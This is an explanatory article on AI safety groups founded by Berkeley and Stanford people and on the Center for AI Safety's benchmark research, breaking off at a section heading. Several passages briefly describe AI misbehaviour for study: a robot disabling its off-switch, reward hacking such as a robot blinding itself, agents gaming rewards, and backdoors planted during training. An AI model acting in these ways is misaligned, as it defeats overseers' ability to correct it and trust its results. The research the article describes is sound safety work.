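# AI safety organizations founded by Berkeley and Stanford students and faculty

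## The Berkeley and Stanford research groups and the organizations that came from them

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Many of them trained in the San Francisco Bay Area, at Stanford or the University of California, Berkeley. Since about 2021, students and professors from both universities have founded their own organizations, including the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on AI risk; FAR.AI, which studies how AI systems fail under attack; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models; and MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors. Each is a spinout in the sense that it grew out of a university group through its people, program or research agenda, whether or not the university licensed anything to it or holds shares in it.

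It is still unclear how much academic training shaped these organizations, and whether they draw safety researchers away from the universities. Both answers depend on how a university research group works.

### How a doctorate in machine learning works

A doctoral student in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, trains much like an apprentice. The student joins a research group, which consists of a professor and the doctoral students and postdocs (researchers who already hold a doctorate) the professor supervises. These groups are small. Berkeley's computer science division has over 50 professors and about 225 graduate students, or four to five students per professor.

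A graduate student's advisor, who is a professor, has a good deal of power. According to the *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) of UC Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, the advisor supervises and evaluates the research, decides when the thesis is ready and is the first person to ask about funding. New students generally spend two semesters looking for an advisor, and those who don't find one cannot continue.

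Students then take two oral examinations. Computer science students take the preliminary one by their third semester, before two professors, and it lasts up to an hour. For the qualifying examination, a student presents a research area or a thesis plan to a committee of four, which the advisor may join but not chair. Students also have to teach. The department aims for them to finish the degree in 11 semesters, or five and a half years. Stanford's degree takes about as long, an average of five to six years according to Stanford Computer Science's *PhD*, and first-year students there can try three laboratories before choosing an advisor.

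In practice a student's reputation rests on papers, and machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS is one of the largest. Under NeurIPS's 2026 main-track handbook, authors submit at most nine pages of main text with their names removed, and nobody may review work by their own advisor, student or recent co-author. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions, just under a quarter.

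By custom, the student who did most of the work on a paper is listed first and the supervisor last, which can make it hard for outsiders to tell who deserves credit. One example is MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models) that covers 57 subjects. Dan Hendrycks was the first author, and his supervisor, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, was the last. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, credits Steinhardt with designing MMLU, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks* lists it among Hendrycks's contributions.

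A nonprofit can do the same kind of research as a university group and publish it in the same places, since none of this publishing requires a university post. At NeurIPS, almost the only obstacle is that an author without an institutional email address may wait up to two weeks for a new account. But a nonprofit cannot grant degrees by itself. UC Berkeley EECS allows a distinguished outsider to advise a doctoral student only by special request and only with a regular Berkeley professor as co-advisor.

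### The professors and their groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, would provide most of the center's funding. CHAI worked on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to work out what a person really wants instead of relying only on its initial programming.

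The "off-switch game" of 2017 is an early example of this style of research, in which a small theoretical model yields a provable result. The doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisors used it to study when a robot would let a human turn it off. In the model, an action has a value $U$ that the human knows but the robot does not. If the robot acts, its expected payoff is $E[U]$; if it shuts itself down, it gets 0. If it waits, and the human lets it proceed only when $U$ is positive, its expected payoff is $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the better of the other two. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch, at least while the human judges well.

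The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) includes more than one research group. Its *Our People* page lists Berkeley professors besides Russell, including Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, and faculty at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Its alumni include Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI; Vael Gates, who went to work there; and Daniel Filan of MATS. Hendrycks, now director of the Center for AI Safety, is also listed, but his advisors were Steinhardt and Dawn Song, so being listed as an alum does not mean someone studied under Russell. University and nonprofit are not clearly separated even within CHAI, where Russell's assistant is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles hiring, purchasing and grants for university research groups.

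Steinhardt works in Berkeley's statistics and EECS departments. *Fellows Community*, a directory of researchers funded by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, lists his interests in 2023 as interpretability (explaining a model's behavior by examining its internal workings), truthfulness, reward hacking and forecasting progress in machine learning. Schmidt Sciences funded his project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems.

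Song came to AI safety from computer security, where researchers assume that someone is trying to break the system. She co-founded a company, Virtue AI. MATS, one of the spinouts, lists her as a mentor on its page *Dawn Song*.

Percy Liang is the most relevant Stanford professor here. *Percy Liang*, a page from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes his work on open language models and rigorous benchmarking, and his earlier work on robustness and interpretability. Liang received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011 and then supervised Steinhardt's at Stanford. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, where he and Song supervised Hendrycks. Because these researchers moved between the two universities, it is hard to credit a style of research to just one of them.

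The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program of faculty and students concerned with risks to human survival. MATS began under SERI.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The closest thing to an early shared agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in June 2016. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) announced it on Google's research blog as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the six people who wrote it, three worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two were doctoral students: Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano, who later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, at Berkeley. No professor from either university was an author. LawZero's biography of Steinhardt credits him with writing the paper but doesn't mention his five co-authors.

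The subject was accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or have the right one but find it too expensive to check often, or the system may go wrong while it is learning. From these causes Amodei and colleagues drew five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

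- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out candy wrappers and set aside lost phones, but it cannot ask a human about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
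- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented these as ordinary machine learning problems that researchers could study with experiments, and it suggested approaches to each. For side effects, one suggestion was to penalize change, measured as the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the initial one. But a robot with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make or that happen naturally. A better baseline is the future that would have followed had the robot done nothing. This also fails in some cases, because a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Another suggestion was to compare against a policy already known to be safe. The paper also discussed CHAI's work as one possible approach to side effects, but described practical systems as still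 a long way off.

Public debate had dwelt on superintelligent machines, but Amodei and colleagues argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents." That argument probably helped the field as much as any of the five problems did. A failure that a student can reproduce in a small simulation, measure and partly fix makes a better thesis topic than a worry about the distant future, and it fits in a nine-page paper that reviewers can judge.

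Five years later, the balance had shifted toward Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, et al., 2021) listed four new problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Two of its four authors, Hendrycks and Steinhardt, were at Berkeley. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI had also co-written the 2016 paper.

### Three kinds of spinout

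The AI safety spinouts left their universities by different routes from the usual company spinout, which is built around an invention. In a usual spinout, the university typically owns the patent or software and licenses it to the company for fees, royalties or shares. Investors then pay for development because the license keeps competitors out.

MATS began as a university program under SERI and later separated from Stanford to become independent. The people who ran it took with them their method of selecting newcomers and matching them with mentors, which involved little that a university could patent.

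Doctoral students took their research beyond the university when they founded the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. At Berkeley, Hendrycks built benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, which tests how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. The Center for AI Safety still produces benchmarks. In September 2026 it released CheatBench, which measures how AI agents game their rewards and follows directly from the reward hacking problem described in 2016. Gleave showed during his doctorate that an opponent behaving almost at random could make a trained AI player fail. His FAR.AI profile lists a 2023 paper that describes a related attack on a superhuman Go program. Such ideas were already public in conference papers, so the founders needed no license to continue working on them. According to CHAI, Gleave finished his doctorate in 2023, a year after FAR.AI began.

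Transluce's founder, Jacob Steinhardt, kept his professorship. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) lists him as both an associate professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, which launched in October 2024, and according to LawZero's biography he still runs his university group. Of the four organizations, Transluce looks most like the usual spinoff company, because it builds technology close to its founder's academic work. His project on AI systems that explain other AI systems was under way at Berkeley a year before the launch. But Transluce is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and it develops open-source tools that anyone may use, so an exclusive license would defeat the purpose.

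FAR.AI and Transluce came only partly from Berkeley and Stanford. Of FAR.AI's first four leaders, one came from New York University and one from Columbia. Transluce's other founder, Sarah Schwettmann, earned her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, is a research scientist there.

| Organization | Founders | Tie to Berkeley or Stanford | Year | Legal form |
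|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Organizers at SERI | Began as a Stanford program | 2021 | Part of SERI at first; now an independent nonprofit |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Hendrycks: Berkeley doctorate under Steinhardt and Song. Zhang: Stanford student | 2022 | Nonprofit |
| FAR.AI (partial case) | Adam Gleave and others | Gleave: Berkeley doctorate under Russell. Two of the first four leaders: New York University and Columbia | 2022 | Nonprofit |
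| Transluce (partial case) | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Steinhardt: Stanford doctorate under Liang, Berkeley professor. Schwettmann: from MIT | 2024 | Nonprofit |

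## Why researchers set up organizations outside the university

Around 2021, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley had students, colleagues and usually some grant money, but had more trouble getting professional engineers, quick hiring and purchasing, large amounts of computing power, help with communication, and credit for work that didn't lead to a paper. Much of the evidence that these shortages mattered comes from people who were raising money to fix them, so it warrants some caution.

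### What university groups lacked

Research groups rely on students for most of their labor, and the University of California (UC) limits how many hours those students can work. Graduate students may work 10 or 20 hours a week, according to UC's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026). Their pay follows a fixed scale. The UC Office of the President's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* lists rates from $21.08 to $41.30 an hour for mid-2022.

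Students also had little reason to do engineering. In a grant proposal, BERI (2017) listed work that CHAI needed: releasing its software for others to use, reproducing published results, and turning theoretical algorithms into working code. BERI argued that this work often does nothing for a young academic's career, because universities mainly reward written research, but that an engineer heading for industry could be proud of it. After talking with professors and students, Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main donor, concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support, and gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for the center.

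Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has made a broader complaint about credit. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) wrote that academic incentives are "mostly unrelated to real-world impact." They still recommended the degree for its mentors, the freedom to choose a topic and the three to five years of near-guaranteed funding, and they thought many nonprofits were worse at training people to lead research.

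Slow administration was a more everyday problem. Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI, gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (posted under the forum name sawyer, 2022): hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, paying for monthly software subscriptions, and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support. None of these is expensive, but each needs an exception or a form, and the researcher needs the result within the week.

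Whoever was available often did the communication work. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had created and was maintaining CHAI's website. After BERI lent CHAI a web developer, Milli reported that the developer usually finished requests the same day and that this left more time for learning about AI safety. BERI also planned to offer an illustrator and someone to format papers.

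There is less evidence from this period that researchers set up organizations to get more computing power. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a doctorate, describes regularly dropping ideas for experiments because the computing seemed out of reach, but this is one person's experience. In its 2022 launch announcement, FAR.AI gave a shortage of collaborators as its reason for starting and didn't mention computing. It later built a computing cluster for its staff and partner organizations, and the Center for AI Safety runs one that outside researchers can use.

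### BERI's way around the rules

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Its grant proposal from that year describes how it works:

1. A research group asks for something it can't easily get, such as a programmer or an event organizer.
2. BERI's director, with advisors, judges how much the task matters and whether someone else could do it.
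3. BERI hires the person or buys the item itself. It typically tries out new workers on small projects for two months before offering them larger ones.
4. BERI pays with donors' money, and the research group gets the help free.

In an early case, BERI hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first conference because the center was arranging it at short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable. Berkeley's hiring procedures did not apply, since the coordinator worked for BERI and the money never entered a university account.

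This arrangement was fast but not obviously cheap. BERI asked for $403,890 for a year and a half, about 40% of it for its own core operations. By comparison, UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2021) sets the university's share at 10.5% of a research gift, meaning money given to a professor or research program without contractual conditions. Grants with conditions cost more to run through the university. *Contracts & Grants*, a page from Berkeley's science museum, the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives a rate of 60.5% on top of most direct research costs under a 2024 agreement. But a donor who could make a gift instead had little to save by going around the university. BERI offered speed and flexibility, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* justifies the 2017 grant on the grounds that universities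 often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on support services.

The best measure of whether this mattered is BERI's January 2022 survey. BERI wrote to 58 people at its 14 university collaborations, mostly people it had helped recently, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own time. Satisfied users were probably more likely to reply, but even if all 30 people who didn't reply had put the first figure at zero, the average would still be about 17%. The university's rules seem to have caused delay or extra work for most projects and to have been a barrier for a sizable minority.

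Demand also grew. BERI had provided over $1 million of support by May 2020, when it opened the service to more university groups (sawyer, 2020, *BERI seeking new collaborators*). By July 2023 the total was over $6 million, according to BERI.

### The Fund for Alignment Research

FAR.AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR). In its launch announcement, FAR explained that its founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but "often lacked the institutional framework and hiring pipeline" to get them. Many capable people also wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. FAR would hire them to work on established researchers' projects.

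The announcement compared FAR, which offered "a technical team as a service," with BERI, which offered "operations as a service." BERI mostly hired people whom a research group had asked for, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own staff. BERI tended to work with whole research groups, and FAR with individual researchers. Unlike BERI, FAR intended to choose whom to help based on its own view of which research was most promising if too many people wanted help.

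The service was free at first, though FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost. An early job advertisement, the Fund for Alignment Research's *Operations Manager*, lists four core partners and the equivalent of six full-time staff. The partners, Gleave, Scott Emmons, Ethan Perez and Claudia Shi, also led FAR. Outside researchers, including the groups of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge, had access only on a trial basis. So although FAR described itself as a service to the field, at first it mainly gave four early-career researchers a staff. Three of them were still doctoral students, two at Berkeley. A student can write papers with other students, but normally can't employ a team of engineers within a professor's group.

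FAR also had a hiring problem, because it was not yet a legal entity and operated through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on a project's behalf. The sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, did not allow FAR to hire employees directly, so its workers were contractors, with engineers on contracts of 6 to 12 months. Some of the advertised work was the kind BERI had described five years earlier, such as writing reliable versions of existing algorithms for others to build on. FAR also advertised for communications specialists and promised them co-authorship or an acknowledgment, depending on their contribution.

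FAR.AI didn't keep its service model for long. By December 2023 it had 12 full-time staff and did most of its research in-house, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It wanted to help develop more research agendas, but its researchers and engineers had limited time. Running its own projects was a small step for a team that already chose projects by its own judgment. FAR.AI's current description of itself, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, covers in-house research, grants to other researchers, and work with AI developers and governments, but no longer mentions a team for hire.

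FAR.AI's stated reason for working outside a university also changed. In 2022, the reason was that academics couldn't easily hire. By late 2023, FAR.AI was choosing research agendas that were too large for individual academics and of little interest to companies, and Pour introduced it similarly in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*. The later reason fits a research laboratory better than a staffing service, and it is not evidence of why FAR.AI was founded.

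### What an engineer cost

FAR advertised $50 to $100 an hour for research engineers. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $100,000 to $200,000.

A graduate researcher at Berkeley cost much less. In 2021–22 the UC scale ran from $44,011 to $86,239 for full-time work, so a student working half time earned $22,006 to $43,120. The employer may also have to cover tuition, fees and health insurance. UC Santa Cruz's *GSR 2021-22 Information and Action Form* puts these at about $6,302 a quarter, or $18,905 for the academic year, and adds a 3.8% benefits charge on pay that doesn't come from a federal grant. Pay and tuition are the same at Berkeley, but campus fees and insurance differ somewhat, so the total is approximate.

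| | Graduate researcher, half time, 2021–22 | FAR engineer, full time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $22,006–$43,120 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Benefits charge | $836–$1,639 | None (contractor) |
| Tuition, fees and insurance | About $18,905 | None |
| Total | About $42,000–$64,000 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Paid hours | About 1,044 | 2,000 |
| Cost per paid hour | About $40–$61 | $50–$100 |

The engineer cost two to three times as much as the student over a year, but much of the difference was because the engineer worked twice as many paid hours. The ranges of cost per paid hour overlap. Students also put unpaid hours into research for their own theses, which makes them cheaper than the table shows. The gap looked wider to the person taking the job, because the student's hourly wage was less than half the engineer's at both ends of the scale.

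A professor with a generous donor could therefore have afforded an engineer. It was harder to find one, hire them quickly for a few months, and offer them work that a university would value. Even FAR's rates were well below what the large AI companies paid, so they were "market pay" only in a loose sense.

### Was it just the money?

A simpler explanation is that donors had a lot to spend on AI safety, which made founding an organization easy. The timing is some evidence for this, since Open Philanthropy dates its first support for FAR to October 2021, nine months before FAR's public launch. The *AI safety researcher career review* also describes funding as plentiful for talented researchers and says the field mainly needed people who could use it.

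But donors also funded work inside universities. Open Philanthropy had funded the launch of CHAI, and the career review counts academic grants among the available money. Since money was available in both places, it can't by itself explain why someone chose to work outside. The purpose of the first FAR grant is more informative. Open Philanthropy gave it so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers, which is close to what university groups said they lacked.

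CHAI's case suggests that university rules did not force researchers to set up outside organizations, since CHAI faced the same rules and stayed at Berkeley. It did so partly with help from BERI, an outside charity. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI received $705,000 in 2019 to continue working with CHAI, including a year's pay for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy later made smaller grants through BERI for Anca Dragan's group at Berkeley and for the group Dylan Hadfield-Menell was by then leading. An outside charity could be enough for a professor who wanted help with an existing program.

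Working through a university group was less useful to people who wanted to run a program but weren't professors. That probably explains FAR.AI better than money or red tape alone. Donors made it affordable and university rules made it attractive, but a new nonprofit also let doctoral students direct a paid team years before they could have led a university group. The two routes were never really rivals. Bernath now sits on the boards of both BERI and FAR.AI, according to sawyer's forum profile, and *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an advisor.

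### The constraints in 2025 and 2026

The minimum pay rate for graduate student researchers rose about 63% in the three years to 2025. Including Berkeley's fees and insurance, a half-time researcher from California without dependents cost roughly $61,000 to $77,000 in 2025–26. Since October 2026, half-time pay has ranged from $3,174 to $4,480 a month, according to UCOP. UC Santa Cruz's *ASE-GSR contract agreement* (2026) reports that the union contract that sets these rates lasts until the end of 2029.

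This is good for students, but a grant of a given size now supports fewer of them, and federal grants have become scarcer. The University of California reports that in 2025 competitive grants from the National Institutes of Health fell by about 22% and new grants from the National Science Foundation by about 25%. Federal agencies also now have to pay for many grants up front, so they can support fewer projects at a time. The university published these figures while negotiating with the union, so it had reason to stress how tight money was. Even so, a safety group that depends on federal grants is probably worse off than it was in 2022.

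The need for computing power is a stronger argument for working outside the university than it was when FAR began. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from late 2025, estimates that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that." None of the four spinouts is either, but they have an advantage in experiments that are too large for a typical university group and still far smaller than training a leading model.

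Hiring and purchasing seem to have changed least. In 2023 BERI still offered academics services "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels," and Russell's assistant is still a BERI employee.

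## Center for AI Safety: benchmark research from doctoral work to 2026

Dan Hendrycks spent much of his Berkeley doctorate writing tests for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded in 2022, still writes them, partly with the same people. Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika worked with him on MMLU in 2020 and later joined the center.

Hendrycks's first paper was unrelated to safety. In a September 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*), he recalled wanting to show first that he could do ordinary machine learning research. In the first week of an internship in 2016, he came up with the GELU, an activation function, which sets how strongly each unit of a neural network responds to its input. The older ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has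 a sharp corner at zero. The GELU smooths the corner by multiplying the input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. According to SCAI, it became the default in nearly all leading models, including GPT-3.

Hendrycks had an intuition for the GELU but no theory of why it works better, and he didn't think it needed one. He had learned the field through computer vision, where researchers judged methods mainly by their scores, so whoever wrote the tests had a lot of influence over what everyone else worked on.

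One of his early tests, ImageNet-C (2019), adds effects such as blur and noise to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images.

### How MMLU works

MMLU grew out of a test of ethics. Models were starting to do well on Hendrycks's ethical scenarios, so he looked for harder ones and settled on legal questions, then expanded to questions from almost any exam people take. By his account, the team spent about a month copying and pasting questions.

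Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe the result: 15,908 questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The team set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for adjusting settings, which left 14,079 for the test itself. Scoring needs no human judge:

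1. The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, followed by up to five sample questions with their answers.
2. The real question comes next, with its four options and the word "Answer:".
3. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the likeliest letter counts as its answer.
4. The score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

Guessing gives 25%, so a low score overstates how many questions a model can answer. A model that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest should score $k + (1-k)/4$. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%, which is what a model would get if it could answer about a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26%, about the same as chance. UnifiedQA, a model smaller than the largest GPT-3 and trained on other sets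 of questions, scored highest at 48.9%.

Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of people who sat the original exams and on educated guesses where they had no such figures. No single person is an expert in all 57 subjects, so the estimate describes a group of specialists.

The large number of questions makes the overall score fairly precise. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a model scoring near 50%, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points on the whole test. A subject with 100 questions has a margin of about 10 points, which is too wide to distinguish two models with similar scores.

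GPT-3's scores still varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. That weakness led Hendrycks to build MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that the model has to solve without answer options.

Leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU by September 2024. By January 2025 they were above 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the center's successor to MMLU. Scores that high no longer show which of the best models is better. The answer key also contains errors, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. Hendrycks doubted that the models had simply memorized the answers, because memorization should have made every subject equally easy, and the subjects that had been hard for models two years earlier, such as professional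 law, were still harder than the rest.

### Turning safety into measurable problems

MMLU measured what models could do, but safety researchers had few comparable tests of their own. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues tried to give machine learning researchers safety problems they could start on at once. They had three reasons for not waiting:

- Designers make many of the decisions that determine a system's safety early on. The internet's designers did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not made up for it.
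- Safety methods need time to prove themselves. Mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four color theorem for years before one of them found the mistake.
- Competition pushes companies to cut corners, as it did Boeing with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

For each problem, they explained the danger and then suggested experiments, often including a new benchmark. One danger is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone plants during training. For example, a face recognition system might work normally but unlock a door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Researchers can study this as a contest in which one side plants backdoors and the other tries to detect them. The center later helped run such a contest at the NeurIPS conference and reported over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

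The paper took a practical tone partly to suit its readers. Hendrycks later explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He wrote this in a post in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series in which he and a co-author made the longer argument to people already worried about such risks.

The series recommended that safety researchers copy what had worked in machine learning by breaking a distant goal into small problems they could test now, agreeing on how to measure progress, and convincing anonymous reviewers. It also said that safety research, unlike ordinary machine learning research, should not make AI systems more capable in general. It called such side effects "capabilities externalities."

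Image models that classify ordinary pictures better also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. If the trend plotted in the series held, even a perfect classifier would reach only about 88% on the usual measure of anomaly detection, so researchers would still need to find methods that beat the trend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asked researchers to report a method's effects on safety and on general capability together.

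A strict reading of the rule would discourage work on methods that make a system both safer and more useful. The rule was also hard to apply in 2022, because nobody had checked which of the field's many safety benchmarks measured something separate from capability.

### "Safetywashing"

The center and researchers at several universities made that check two years later. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot) to test whether a model's general ability predicts its safety scores. If it does, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing," whether or not the company intends to mislead.

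The first of the method's three steps is to put the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, into a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each column is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores don't count for more.

The second step reduces each row to one number. Principal component analysis finds $PC_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and model $i$'s capability score is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. For the chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

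The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge test | Math test | Capability score | Honesty quiz | Attacks resisted |
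|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | −2.0 | 35% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0.0 | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 20% | −0.5 | 45% | 80% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 65% | 50% |
| E | 70% | 50% | 2.0 | 60% | 70% |

With two positively correlated tests, $PC_1$ weights both equally, at $1/\sqrt{2}$. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on each, so its capability score is $(-1.41 - 1.41)/\sqrt{2}$, or −2. The order from weakest to strongest is A, C, B, D, E. The honesty quiz gives the same order except that D and E are swapped.

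Spearman's formula is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. It gives $1 - 12/120$, or 90%, for the quiz and $1 - 132/120$, or −10%, for resistance to attacks. A company that replaced model C with model E could advertise a rise from 45% to 60% on the honesty quiz even if it had done nothing to improve honesty. Resistance to attacks would have fallen from 80% to 70%.

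Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 81.5%. Several well-known safety benchmarks were about that close to general capability:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
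| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about text that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
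| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly tracked capability. Many of the same scores correlated about as strongly with the computation used to train a model, and for TruthfulQA that correlation was 83.1%.

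Sometimes a benchmark tracked accuracy because of its scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better, but that score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always has 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for the first model and $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for the second. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

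The paper's criticism extended to benchmarks that Hendrycks, its last author, had helped create. These included ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs on which scores had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on ordinary images. In 2022, *Pragmatic AI Safety* had recommended teaching models ethics as an area of research unlikely to raise general capability. The ETHICS result shows that more capable models tend to score higher on the benchmark. It doesn't quite refute the recommendation, because the method cannot detect whether work on ethics makes models more capable, which was the concern in 2022.

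Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low or negative correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. WMDP scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively, because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects. WMDP passes the test because a company cannot improve its score simply by building a more capable model.

The center's researchers recommended that publishers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, and that researchers work on problems that bigger models alone won't solve. They doubted that people would follow instructions on how to use a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, included one set of questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure. Scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Early research on corrupted images had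 used measures that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

They judged theory more harshly, calling alignment theory, which reasons from high-level risks down to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing what to work on. The results support a narrower claim, that such reasoning is a poor way to predict which benchmarks will track capability. A theorist worried about the behavior of much more advanced systems could accept every number in the table and still object that no existing benchmark tests for that behavior.

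### Did MMLU and MATH speed up AI development?

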